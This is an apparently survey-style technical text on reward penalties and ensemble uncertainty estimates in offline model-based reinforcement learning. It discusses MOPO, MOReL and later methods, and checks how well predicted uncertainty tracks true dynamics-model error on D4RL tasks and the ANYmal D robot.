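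The penalty is this large because the theory assumes that any error could eliminate all of the policy's future reward. This assumption also weakens the guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, ensuring that $\hat\pi$ falls at most 10 points short of another policy would require an average distance of about 0.0005 along that policy's path.

Gaussian models have a further problem in simulators without randomness. Such a simulator puts all its probability on one next state, while a Gaussian gives no probability to any single point. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, the maximum, however accurate the Gaussian's mean is. As a result, the only admissible penalty under the total variation version, which Yu and colleagues prefer, is the maximum penalty everywhere. The Wasserstein version avoids this problem but requires the assumption about $L_v$.

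Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ in their experiments. On D4RL they tried penalty weights of 1 and 5 with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, and kept the combination with the best final performance. Two datasets did better with other weights, 0.5 and 2. These weights are not directly comparable with 99, because they multiply a predicted standard deviation instead of a total variation distance and the rewards are not capped at 1. Yu and colleagues say that $\lambda$ should be higher if $u$ underestimates the true error and lower if $u$ overestimates it. An offline agent can't tell whether $u$ is too low or too high, and choosing by final performance requires running the candidate policies in the environment.

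### What the algorithm subtracts

MOPO is MBPO with a fixed dataset and a modified reward:

1. Train seven probabilistic dynamics models on the data and keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Draw real states from the data. From each one, let the policy act in the model for one or five steps, with a randomly chosen member of the ensemble supplying each next state.
3. Subtract $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each imagined reward.
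4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic on batches that are 5% real and 95% imagined, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$u(s,a) = \max_{i} \lVert \sigma_i(s,a) \rVert$$

where $\sigma_i$ holds the standard deviations that model $i$ predicts for the next state and reward. Taking the largest across the ensemble is a precaution, but it made little difference: on one task, the maximum gave an average return of 4,141 and the mean 4,166. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that captures both noise and lack of data, and acknowledge that this one "lacks theoretical guarantees".

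Case A shows the problem with including noise in the penalty. Suppose all ensemble members predict the standard deviations listed for the invented cases, and $\lambda = 1$. The model is exactly right at A, so the distance between learned and true dynamics is zero, yet the agent receives a penalty of 2.0 on every visit. The estimate is still admissible at A because it only has to be at least as large as the true error.

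At D the estimate is not admissible. The model's prediction is off by 3 and its predicted standard deviation is 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is about 3 but the penalty is only 0.1. Raising $\lambda$ to 30 would increase the penalty at D to 3, but the agent would then be penalized 60 per visit to A. No single weight can correct an estimate that ranks the two states in the wrong order. Nothing in the training loss makes the predicted variance large at states like D, as Chua and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier.

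### MOPO's results

MOPO scored higher than unpenalised MBPO on eleven of twelve D4RL datasets, with six training runs on each. Its average score was 36.7, against 23.5 for MBPO. On Walker2d medium-replay, which the MOPO paper calls "mixed", MOPO scored 39.0 against 22.2. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 against 56.0. Both methods used the same rollout length on each of these two datasets, so rollout length does not explain either result.

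The scores vary a lot between runs. The standard deviation is 9.6 for MOPO and 12.7 for MBPO on Walker2d medium-replay, and 34.5 for MBPO on Hopper medium-expert. Still, the theorem suggests that MOPO should roughly match the policy that generated the data, and on Hopper medium-expert it scored below behaviour cloning, which reached 111.9. Either the penalty was not admissible or training failed to find the best penalised policy, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

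MOPO was also weak on the medium datasets. On Walker2d it scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the data, scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets are too similar for a model to generalise.

They also built two tasks that a policy can solve only by going beyond the behavior in the data. In halfcheetah-jump, the jumping task mentioned earlier, the new reward adds 15 times the height the robot gains. In ant-angle, the data comes from an Ant learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward is for running at a 30-degree angle. For both tasks, the imagined rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's own because this worked better.

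| Task | Best episode in the data | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | 1,809 | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| ant-angle, 30° | 2,312 | 14 ± 66 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| ant-angle, 45° | 3,169 | – | 2,571 ± 598 |
| ant-angle, 60° | 1,954 | – | 841 ± 1,104 |
| ant-angle, 90° | 839 | – | −503 ± 803 |

The results at 30 degrees and on the jump are good evidence that a penalised policy can benefit from states outside its data, and the Ant succeeded only with the penalty. At 60 and 90 degrees, the penalty was no longer enough. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalise to tasks entirely outside the data.

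They then varied the penalty and kept the rest of MOPO fixed. One variant used the model's true prediction error, which they could obtain from the simulator for two of the four tasks.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
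| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

On HalfCheetah medium-replay, removing the penalty left the average return unchanged. MOPO's advantage over MBPO there (53.1 against 47.3) must therefore come from something else, such as chance or other implementation differences. On the two tasks that the data did not cover, either penalty improved performance greatly.

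Replacing the predicted standard deviation with the true error raised MOPO's return by 9% on HalfCheetah medium-replay and slightly lowered it on the jump task. The accuracy of the penalty therefore can't have been the main limit on MOPO's performance on these tasks. The returns don't show how accurate such penalties are.

### Halting at unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) proposed a harsher alternative at about the same time. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When the policy reaches an unknown pair in a simulated rollout, the rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

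In their theory, a state-action pair counts as known only if the agent can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics is at most some threshold $\alpha$. D would normally count as unknown, and so would a state like C, where the model happens to be right but the agent has no data to prove it.

They set $\kappa$ to the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$, which makes HALT as bad as the worst possible future. Suppose the agent knows how episodes start and can find the best policy in the modified model. The shortfall of that policy $\hat\pi$ from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

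$$\eta[\pi^*] - \eta[\hat\pi] \le \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the optimal policy first enters the unknown part of the real environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the second term is about 73 if that happens at step 100 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. A gap in the data hardly matters if a good policy reaches it late. The first term has the same weakness as MOPO's bound: $\alpha = 0.01$ gives 396, although no two policies can differ by more than 200.

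Kidambi and colleagues also proved that in some environments, every offline algorithm suffers a comparable loss when the optimal policy visits states missing from the data, so this dependence on coverage is not specific to their method.

The practical version replaces the guarantee with ensemble disagreement. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

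$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i(s,a) - \mu_j(s,a) \rVert$$

A case counts as unknown when the difference between the models' predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. For four models and one state variable, this difference is between 2 and 2.8 times the disagreement defined earlier, and that range is narrow enough to apply the rule to the invented cases. The examples below use a threshold of 0.2, and $\lambda = 1$ for the soft penalties.

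| Case | True error | Soft penalty, predicted standard deviation | Soft penalty, disagreement | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | 0 | 2.0 | 0.02 | Continue |
| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Halt |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Continue |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful | 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Continue |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Halt |

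The hard rule handles A and B well but lets D through, although the theoretical definition would have stopped it. In both MOReL and MOPO, the states that the theory catches but the code misses are those where all the models are confidently wrong.

Yu and colleagues argue for the soft penalty because it allows the policy to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. Suppose one uncertain step leads to a region where the reward is 1 per step instead of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the higher reward adds about 50 to the discounted return, so the step would still be worthwhile after a single penalty of 5, whereas the hard rule would end the rollout. But the gain of 50 is the model's estimate, and if the better region exists only in the model, the soft penalty is too small to prevent the mistake. If the detector flags the state, imagined rewards cannot compensate for HALT, because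 the rollout ends there.

On D4RL, MOReL did much better than MOPO overall, with an average of 64.4.

| Dataset | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO, soft penalty | MOReL, hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Hopper random | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
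| Hopper medium | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Walker2d random | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |

MOReL scored higher than MOPO on every Hopper and Walker2d dataset and lower, sometimes narrowly, on every HalfCheetah dataset. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so mistakes do more harm there, which may favour MOReL's stricter rule. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of that rule. MOReL also estimates error from model disagreement rather than MOPO's predicted standard deviation, trains its policy with a different algorithm (natural policy gradient), and assumes the reward function is known. Its scores are averaged over the last 100 iterations of three runs,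 while MOPO's come from the final iteration of six.

Kidambi and colleagues provide a better test of the hard rule by comparing the same kind of model-based training with and without it. Without the rule, training at first did about as well as some established offline methods. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its real return then often fell after a few hundred policy updates, as would be expected if the policy were exploiting model errors. With the rule, learning was stable, and the return in the modified model never rose far above the real return.

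### Where penalties stand now

These results from 2020 are no longer competitive. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results on the same twelve kinds of dataset. MOPO now averages 70.3, up from 36.7, but the gain comes from later retuning and a revised release of the data, not from a better penalty. VIPO, another conservative model-based method, has the best average at 83.6. The paper's own method, NEUBAY, uses no penalty and averages 80.1.

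They also tested NEUBAY with a reward penalty. The penalty is a weight times the ensemble disagreement divided by its average over the dataset, so a weight of 1 subtracts one unit of reward at a state with average disagreement.

| Benchmark | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
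| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

NeoRL uses the same three robots with data from more deterministic policies. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. On average, a small penalty did not improve performance on D4RL locomotion and a large one reduced it, while in the mazes even the smallest penalty severely reduced performance.

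The averages hide large gains on some datasets. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random. The comparison also favours using no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for $\lambda = 0$. NEUBAY still uses disagreement to decide when to end a rollout.

Penalties did the most harm on low-quality datasets, where heavy ones significantly lowered scores on six of eight. Ni and colleagues illustrate the reason with a choice between two slot machines. The data covers only the first, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble's disagreement about the second is about ten times higher. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second always pays. Their unpenalised agent, which can remember outcomes, tries the second machine briefly before committing to either. It loses a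 little reward if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. An agent that cannot adapt after deployment would not get this benefit, so the example partly supports giving agents memory.

MOPO's penalty is still a standard component. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it when the agent has a little data from the robot it will control and 200 times as much from a robot with different physics. Plain MOPO, trained on both datasets combined, did poorly on the two tasks shown. Guo and colleagues explain that the larger dataset dominates, so the model learns the wrong robot's dynamics. A penalty based on uncertainty may stay small despite this error, because models trained on so much data from the wrong robot could all be confident and agree with each other. *MOBODY* keeps the penalty but changes the model, using a separate network for each robot's actions.

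### A walking robot trained from logged data

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used the penalty to train a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from logged data. They believe it is the first locomotion policy learned offline with a dynamics model and run successfully on a physical robot.

The RWM-O model takes in the last 32 observations and actions, at 50 steps a second. During training, it predicts eight steps ahead, feeding its own predictions back in, and the loss covers all eight. This trains it on the kind of compounding error that a rollout produces. A recurrent network summarises the history, and five output heads each predict a mean and variance for the next observation. The penalty is the variance of the five means, so unlike MOPO's penalty, it leaves out the predicted noise. Because the heads share the recurrent network, a mistake there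 could affect all five alike and go unpenalised.

Li and colleagues train the policy on the penalised reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. They call this combination MOPO-PPO. Each iteration runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, compared with one or five steps in the original MOPO.

Performance depended heavily on the penalty weight. At $\lambda \le 0.5$, the policy earned high rewards in imagined rollouts but failed on the true dynamics, where it collided or did not walk at all. At $\lambda \ge 2$, the robot stood still or barely moved. A weight of 1 gave steady learning and good walking. The usable range is therefore narrow, and they found it by testing finished policies. They list this tuning as a limitation and say that it may need repeating for each task.

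In simulation, they compared methods on a reaching task for a robot arm and on walking for a humanoid and for ANYmal D, each with four kinds of dataset. MOPO-PPO consistently did best. The versions without a penalty were adequate on the arm when the data covered the task well, but led to falls and collisions on the walking robots. Methods based on soft actor-critic, including the original MOPO, also did much worse at walking, so PPO and the new model are responsible for part of MOPO-PPO's success.

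For the hardware experiment, the robot collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 transitions, while following random speed commands inside a safety boundary. The standard training set in the other experiments held 6 million transitions. The evidence that the resulting policy works is a video of the robot walking.

Li and colleagues present this policy as trained entirely on real data, with no physics simulator, but they qualify this in their appendix. All the real data came from an expert policy that never fell or collided, so the model had to be accurate only in a narrow region, and the penalty kept the policy inside it. They write that this was not enough for fully stable learning, partly because the real data lacked labels for when the knees and feet touched the ground, which the reward calculation needs. They address this by adding simulated data that has these labels. In a renamed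 version of the paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2026), they still call it challenging to apply offline model-based methods robustly to the noisy, biased and incomplete data from real robots.

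## How well uncertainty estimates track true model error

A reward penalty can protect a policy only if the uncertainty estimate is large where the model's error is large. Policy scores are a poor test of this because they also depend on rollout length, the training algorithm and luck. Researchers can test it directly by setting a simulator to a state that the model imagined, applying the same action, and comparing the real next state with the predicted one. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for six uncertainty estimates on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Four of the six ranked errors fairly well. On HalfCheetah they did noticeably worse when the states came from policies that exploited the model, and even the best of them gave mostly false alarms when used to flag the very largest errors.

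### Six estimates from one ensemble

Each estimate uses an ensemble of $B$ probabilistic dynamics models. Model $i$ predicts a Gaussian $\hat p_i$ with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means.

| Estimate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum predicted standard deviation (MOPO's penalty) | $\max_i \lVert \sigma_i \rVert$ |
| Maximum pairwise difference (from MOReL) | $\max_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$ |
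| Ensemble variance | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i (\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2) - \bar\mu^2$ |
| Ensemble standard deviation | the square root of the ensemble variance |
| Log-likelihood variance | $\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log \hat p_i(s')\big]$, with $s'$ drawn from one of the models |
| Leave-one-out divergence | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p_i \,\Vert\, \hat p_{-i}\big)$, with $i$ chosen at random |

For one state variable, the ensemble variance splits into two parts:

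$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

The square of the ensemble standard deviation is the average predicted variance plus the square of the ensemble disagreement. The ensemble standard deviation therefore includes any noise that the models predict, while disagreement and the maximum pairwise difference do not.

The log-likelihood variance is the variance, across all the models, of the log-probability each assigns to a next state generated by one of them. The leave-one-out divergence compares one model's prediction with $\hat p_{-i}$, a single Gaussian that summarises the other models. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

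Both of these scale differences by the predicted noise, so a small difference can get a higher score than a large one. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their KL divergence is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. Two means 0.01 apart with $\sigma = 0.001$ give 50, while two means 1 apart with $\sigma = 1$ give 0.5.

### Two tests against the true error

In the transfer test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and measured its errors on datasets collected by other policies with the same robot. For example, a model trained only on random movements might be tested on an expert's movements.

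The other test uses states that a policy reaches inside the model:

1. Train policies in the model for 500 iterations, from four random seeds and without any penalty.
2. Compare each policy's return in the model with its real return, and keep the five policies that exploit the model most.
3. Let these five act in the model, and record every uncertainty estimate at each step.
4. Load each imagined state and action into the simulator, run it for one step, and record the squared difference between the real and predicted next states.

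Some imagined states may be physically impossible, but the simulator could process almost all of them. To handle the rest, Lu and colleagues limited state values to between −10 and 10.

The main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking transitions by the estimate gives the same order as ranking them by the true error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It ignores scale, so an estimate that is always a tenth of the true error still scores 1.

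| Estimate | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
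| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation is the best or joint best in every column, though its lead over the penalties from MOPO and MOReL is small. The last two estimates, log-likelihood variance and leave-one-out divergence, do poorly. Lu and colleagues point out that other researchers designed them for different conditions, log-likelihood variance for a model with a compressed, well-behaved state and leave-one-out divergence for online learning with much less data.

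The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah is the most worrying result, because the replay test better reflects how a policy uses the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers still need better penalties for the errors that arise in practice. There is no such fall on Hopper, so exploitation doesn't always make errors harder to rank.

Even the replay test may overstate how well the estimate tracks model error. It used policies trained without a penalty, so their training did not favour states where the estimate was low. Training with a penalty favours states where the imagined reward is high and the estimate is low. If the model has large errors where the estimate is low, training will push the policy towards them, and the correlation along its path could be lower than the one in the table.

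The agent penalizes uncertainty by subtracting a fixed multiple of the estimate from the reward, so the size of the estimate matters as well as how it ranks errors. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the estimate and the true model error is to a straight line. In the replay test, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation was 0.52 on HalfCheetah and 0.55 on Hopper.

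### Why a good detector still gives false alarms

Averaged over 30,000 imagined rollouts, the model's error tends to grow with each step. But in individual rollouts the error jumps at some steps and often falls back afterwards, so Lu and colleagues also tested how well the uncertainty estimates detect these spikes. They labelled the transitions with the largest errors as positives, using cutoffs at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. They then repeated the test with labels based on the distance from an imagined state and action to the nearest one in the dataset.

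They scored detection in two ways. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged transitions that are true positives. Average precision summarises it over all alarm thresholds, and guessing gives the share of positives in the data. For the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots, the results were:

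| Percentile cutoff | AUC, model error | Average precision, model error | AUC, distance from data | Average precision, distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 95th | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 99th | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

As the cutoff rises, AUC for model error improves slightly while average precision falls by more than half. Both can happen because large errors become rarer. Take an invented detector that flags 80% of the bad transitions and 10% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.93 allows, and apply it to 10,000 transitions:

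- If 10% are bad, it flags 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and 900 of the 9,000 others, so 47% of its alarms are correct.
- If 1% are bad, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 others, so 7% of its alarms are correct.

The detector separates bad transitions from good ones equally well at the 90th and 99th percentile thresholds. Precision, unlike AUC, depends on the share of transitions that are bad. An average precision of 0.25 at the 99th percentile is 25 times what guessing would achieve, compared with 5.5 times at the 90th.

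Precision matters a great deal for an agent that ends a rollout at every alarm. If the agent tried to stop only at the worst 1% of errors, most of its stops would be at other transitions. Some of those transitions have errors just below the cutoff, though, so stopping there may still help.

### Far from the data but correct

The ensemble standard deviation was better at detecting model error than at detecting states far from the data, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.79 at the 90th percentile. The AUCs were nearly equal at the 99th percentile (0.93 and 0.90), so the estimates do detect the most extreme distances.

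In one rollout from a Hopper model, prediction error does not consistently rise with distance from the training data. The model predicts wrongly at one point where the imagined states closely resemble the data, and accurately at another where they do not. Lu and colleagues also noticed that spikes in model error tend to come before periods when the imagined states are far from the data. A natural explanation is that one bad prediction puts the robot in a state that no real policy reached, and the model then predicts correctly from there.

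A model can predict accurately far from its data because the same physics applies everywhere. If it has learned how a motor's torque changes the speed of a knee, it can often apply this to combinations of joint angles it has never seen, but the distance measure treats any such combination as unfamiliar. The opposite failure is likely near ground contact, where a tiny difference in height determines whether the foot touches the floor, so two states can be close together in the data but have quite different outcomes.

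Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may owe some of their success to learning from states outside the dataset's distribution that the model still predicts correctly. A rule that kept the policy close to the data would exclude these states. The researchers also offer another explanation for the weak link between uncertainty estimates and distance from the data. Neural networks can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, so every model in the ensemble can treat an unfamiliar state as familiar. A low estimate far from the data could therefore reflect either an accurate prediction or this failure, and the estimate alone cannot distinguish them.

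### Ensemble size and the shape of the penalty

Ensemble size affects both the accuracy of an estimate and its scale. Estimates that take a maximum over models tend to grow as models are added, even if the underlying uncertainty stays the same. If the models' predictions of one state variable are independent draws from a Gaussian, the maximum pairwise difference averages 2.3 times its standard deviation with 5 models and 3.5 times with 15. A penalty weight that suited the small ensemble would be about 50% too high for the large one. In Lu and colleagues' measurements, the ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least with ensemble size.

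Adding models to the ensemble did not reliably make the uncertainty estimates more accurate. Their correlation with true error rose with ensemble size in some settings and fell in others, depending on the robot, the dataset and the type of estimate. Lu and colleagues recommend tuning the number of models, and note that an agent can use different numbers of models to generate transitions and to estimate uncertainty. MOPO already does this, using five models to generate transitions and all seven to compute the uncertainty penalty.

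In *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022) tested ensembles of up to 100 models on a task closer to policy performance, which was to predict which of two policies would earn more from given starting states over 10 to 50 steps. The ensemble's majority vote is the answer, and the size of the majority is the confidence. The score is the error rate averaged over all confidence cutoffs, from answering only the most confident items to answering every item, so lower is better. Going from 10 to 100 models changed the score from 0.209 to 0.219 on HalfCheetah and from 0.072 to 0.068 on Walker2d, and left it at 0.141 on Hopper. The confidence was still informative, since random confidence would have scored about 0.37 on HalfCheetah.

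A larger ensemble can also make the agent more cautious. In Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, the agent draws several models, keeps the ones that predict the lowest future value, and learns from a weighted average of those. When it drew more models but still kept only five, the five it kept were more pessimistic. Raising the number drawn from 5 to 12 lowered the score on HalfCheetah medium-expert from 113.9 to 106.4. Lin and colleagues cite the 2021 study for the link between uncertainty and error. Their own check compares uncertainty with estimated values, so it adds no new evidence about true error.

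The distribution of an estimate's values also matters. The ensemble variance and standard deviation rank transitions almost identically, but squaring exaggerates the extremes. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 on 99% of transitions and 1 on the rest, and the penalty weight is chosen so that the average penalty is 0.1. The penalty on the rare transitions is then about 0.9 if it uses the standard deviation and about 5 if it uses the variance.

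| Penalty | On ordinary transitions | On the uncertain 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.05 | 5.0 |

When the variance is used as the penalty, the penalty is small for ordinary transitions and so large for uncertain ones that few rewards could offset it. Lu and colleagues found that the variance never performed well on Hopper but gave significant gains on HalfCheetah. They suggest that the shape of the penalty may matter as much as its accuracy.

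### Retuning MOPO

Lu and colleagues then searched for better MOPO settings for each of the twelve D4RL datasets. The search covered all six estimates, the penalty weight, rollouts of 1 to 50 steps and ensembles of 1 to 15 models. The settings they found averaged a score of 65.2, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO with its original settings. The improvement was statistically significant on nine datasets.

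The search chose the ensemble standard deviation six times, the ensemble variance three times and MOPO's original penalty three times. It kept the original penalty for Hopper medium-expert, where the original MOPO had done worse than MBPO with no penalty. The score on that dataset rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with 12 models, a penalty weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The weight and rollout length were both far above the values Yu and colleagues had tried. So MOPO's failure there came mainly from the settings, and an accurate ranking of errors was not enough to prevent it.

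This also changes the comparison with MOReL, whose average of 64.4 had looked far better than MOPO's. Lu and colleagues add that MOReL used a later release of D4RL with better Hopper data, and that its published code lacks the HALT state the paper describes. It is therefore unclear whether the hard rule had any advantage.

Searching separately on every dataset is unrealistic for an offline agent. A more practical version used rollouts of 20 steps, the ensemble standard deviation from ten models, and a rule that adjusts the weight to keep the average penalty near a fixed target. With these settings on all twelve datasets, the average was 49.0, so about half of the improvement remains without tuning for each dataset.

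### What the estimates miss

Both the simulators in these tests are deterministic, so all prediction error is the model's mistake and a state like case A can't occur. This favours estimates that include predicted variance. With no real noise to learn, a high predicted variance can only reflect errors that the model made in training. The invented cases show how the ensemble standard deviation could behave in a noisier world, if every model predicts the standard deviation given for its case:

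| Case | True error | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | 0 | 2.00 |
| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0 | 0.11 |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful | 3 | 0.11 |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 3 | 2.24 |

A gets the second-highest score even though the model is exactly right there. On a robot with noisy sensors or in a random environment, the best estimate in the 2021 tests might therefore rank errors less accurately than plain disagreement. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that offline model-based work had only covered deterministic environments.

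C and D still look identical under all six estimates. Adding models to the ensemble won't help, because it only measures the disagreement at D more precisely, and that disagreement is still 0.05.

The correlations show that cases like D were not the norm on these two robots, since a rank correlation of 0.79 would be impossible if most large errors came with low uncertainty. But a good number of such errors could still occur, and a policy needs only one with high predicted reward to exploit the model.

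### Single models against ensembles

If predicted variance carries much of the information, a single model might be able to replace an ensemble. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) tested this on Hopper with an autoregressive model, which predicts the next state one variable at a time and uses each predicted value to predict the next. This suits a robot whose joint angles and speeds depend on one another. The uncertainty penalty is the model's own predicted standard deviation.

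They measured calibration, which is whether errors are as large as the model predicts. For each held-out transition, the true value has a position in the predicted distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If calibration is perfect, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these positions and that of an even spread, so a value of 0 means perfect calibration.

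| Hopper dataset | KS, ordinary single model | KS, autoregressive model | KS, ensemble | Score, ordinary single model | Score, autoregressive model | Score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.146 | 0.134 | 0.217 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| medium | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.233 | 33.1 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| medium-replay | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.190 | 33.2 | 70.6 | 29.0 |
| medium-expert | – | 0.059 | 0.227 | – | 64.2 | 32.1 |

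The ensemble had the worst calibration because it overestimated its error. Benechehab and colleagues explain that each member's predicted variance was already about right, and the ensemble then added the spread between the members' means.

The scores are less convincing than the calibration results. Each comes from three training runs on one robot and is the best real score that a policy reached at any point in training. The ensemble was also a weak baseline. The retuned ensembles of Lu and colleagues scored 69.3 on Hopper medium, 90.8 on medium-replay and 105.8 on medium-expert, using an older release of the data that is harder for Hopper. The autoregressive model beat those ensembles only on the random dataset, by 31.3 to 12.1.

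Good one-step calibration did not ensure accurate longer predictions. After ten steps on the random dataset, the autoregressive model explained 50% of the variance in the true states, compared with 94% for the ensemble. Because the calibration test used held-out data from the same dataset, it did not measure calibration in states like C and D.

Koul and colleagues had also tried autoregressive models inside ensembles and found that they did not significantly improve confidence estimates. These models scored 0.249 on HalfCheetah, against 0.219 for ordinary models (lower is better), and about the same as ordinary models on Hopper and Walker2d. Adding a fixed random network to each ensemble member, to make the members disagree more where data is scarce, improved the score on Walker2d from 0.068 to 0.057 but worsened it on HalfCheetah from 0.219 to 0.236. The evidence for replacing ensembles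 with a single model therefore comes from one robot.

### Right order, wrong size

In the most detailed recent check, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released dynamics model that Li, Krause and Hutter used for their walking robot, ANYmal D, and rebuilt it from the published description. Over 100-step forecasts, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. Part of this correlation could arise because both quantities can grow with each step, but disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did.

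The disagreement was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for Gaussian errors, 68% of the true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. For the released model at 100 steps, only 4.6% did. As a rough guide, Gaussian errors would need a standard deviation about 17 times the disagreement to give that figure.

Singh identifies two causes: the five output heads share a recurrent network, and the released code feeds their average prediction back to all five at every step, which stops their differences from accumulating. Letting each head continue from its own prediction raised the coverage to 33%.

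A larger penalty weight can correct an estimate that is always too small by the same factor. In this model, however, the error grows faster than the disagreement as the rollout gets longer, so a weight that is right for early steps would be too low for later ones. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each forecast length restored the 68% coverage on the released model, but the largest errors were still more common than the rescaled values implied.

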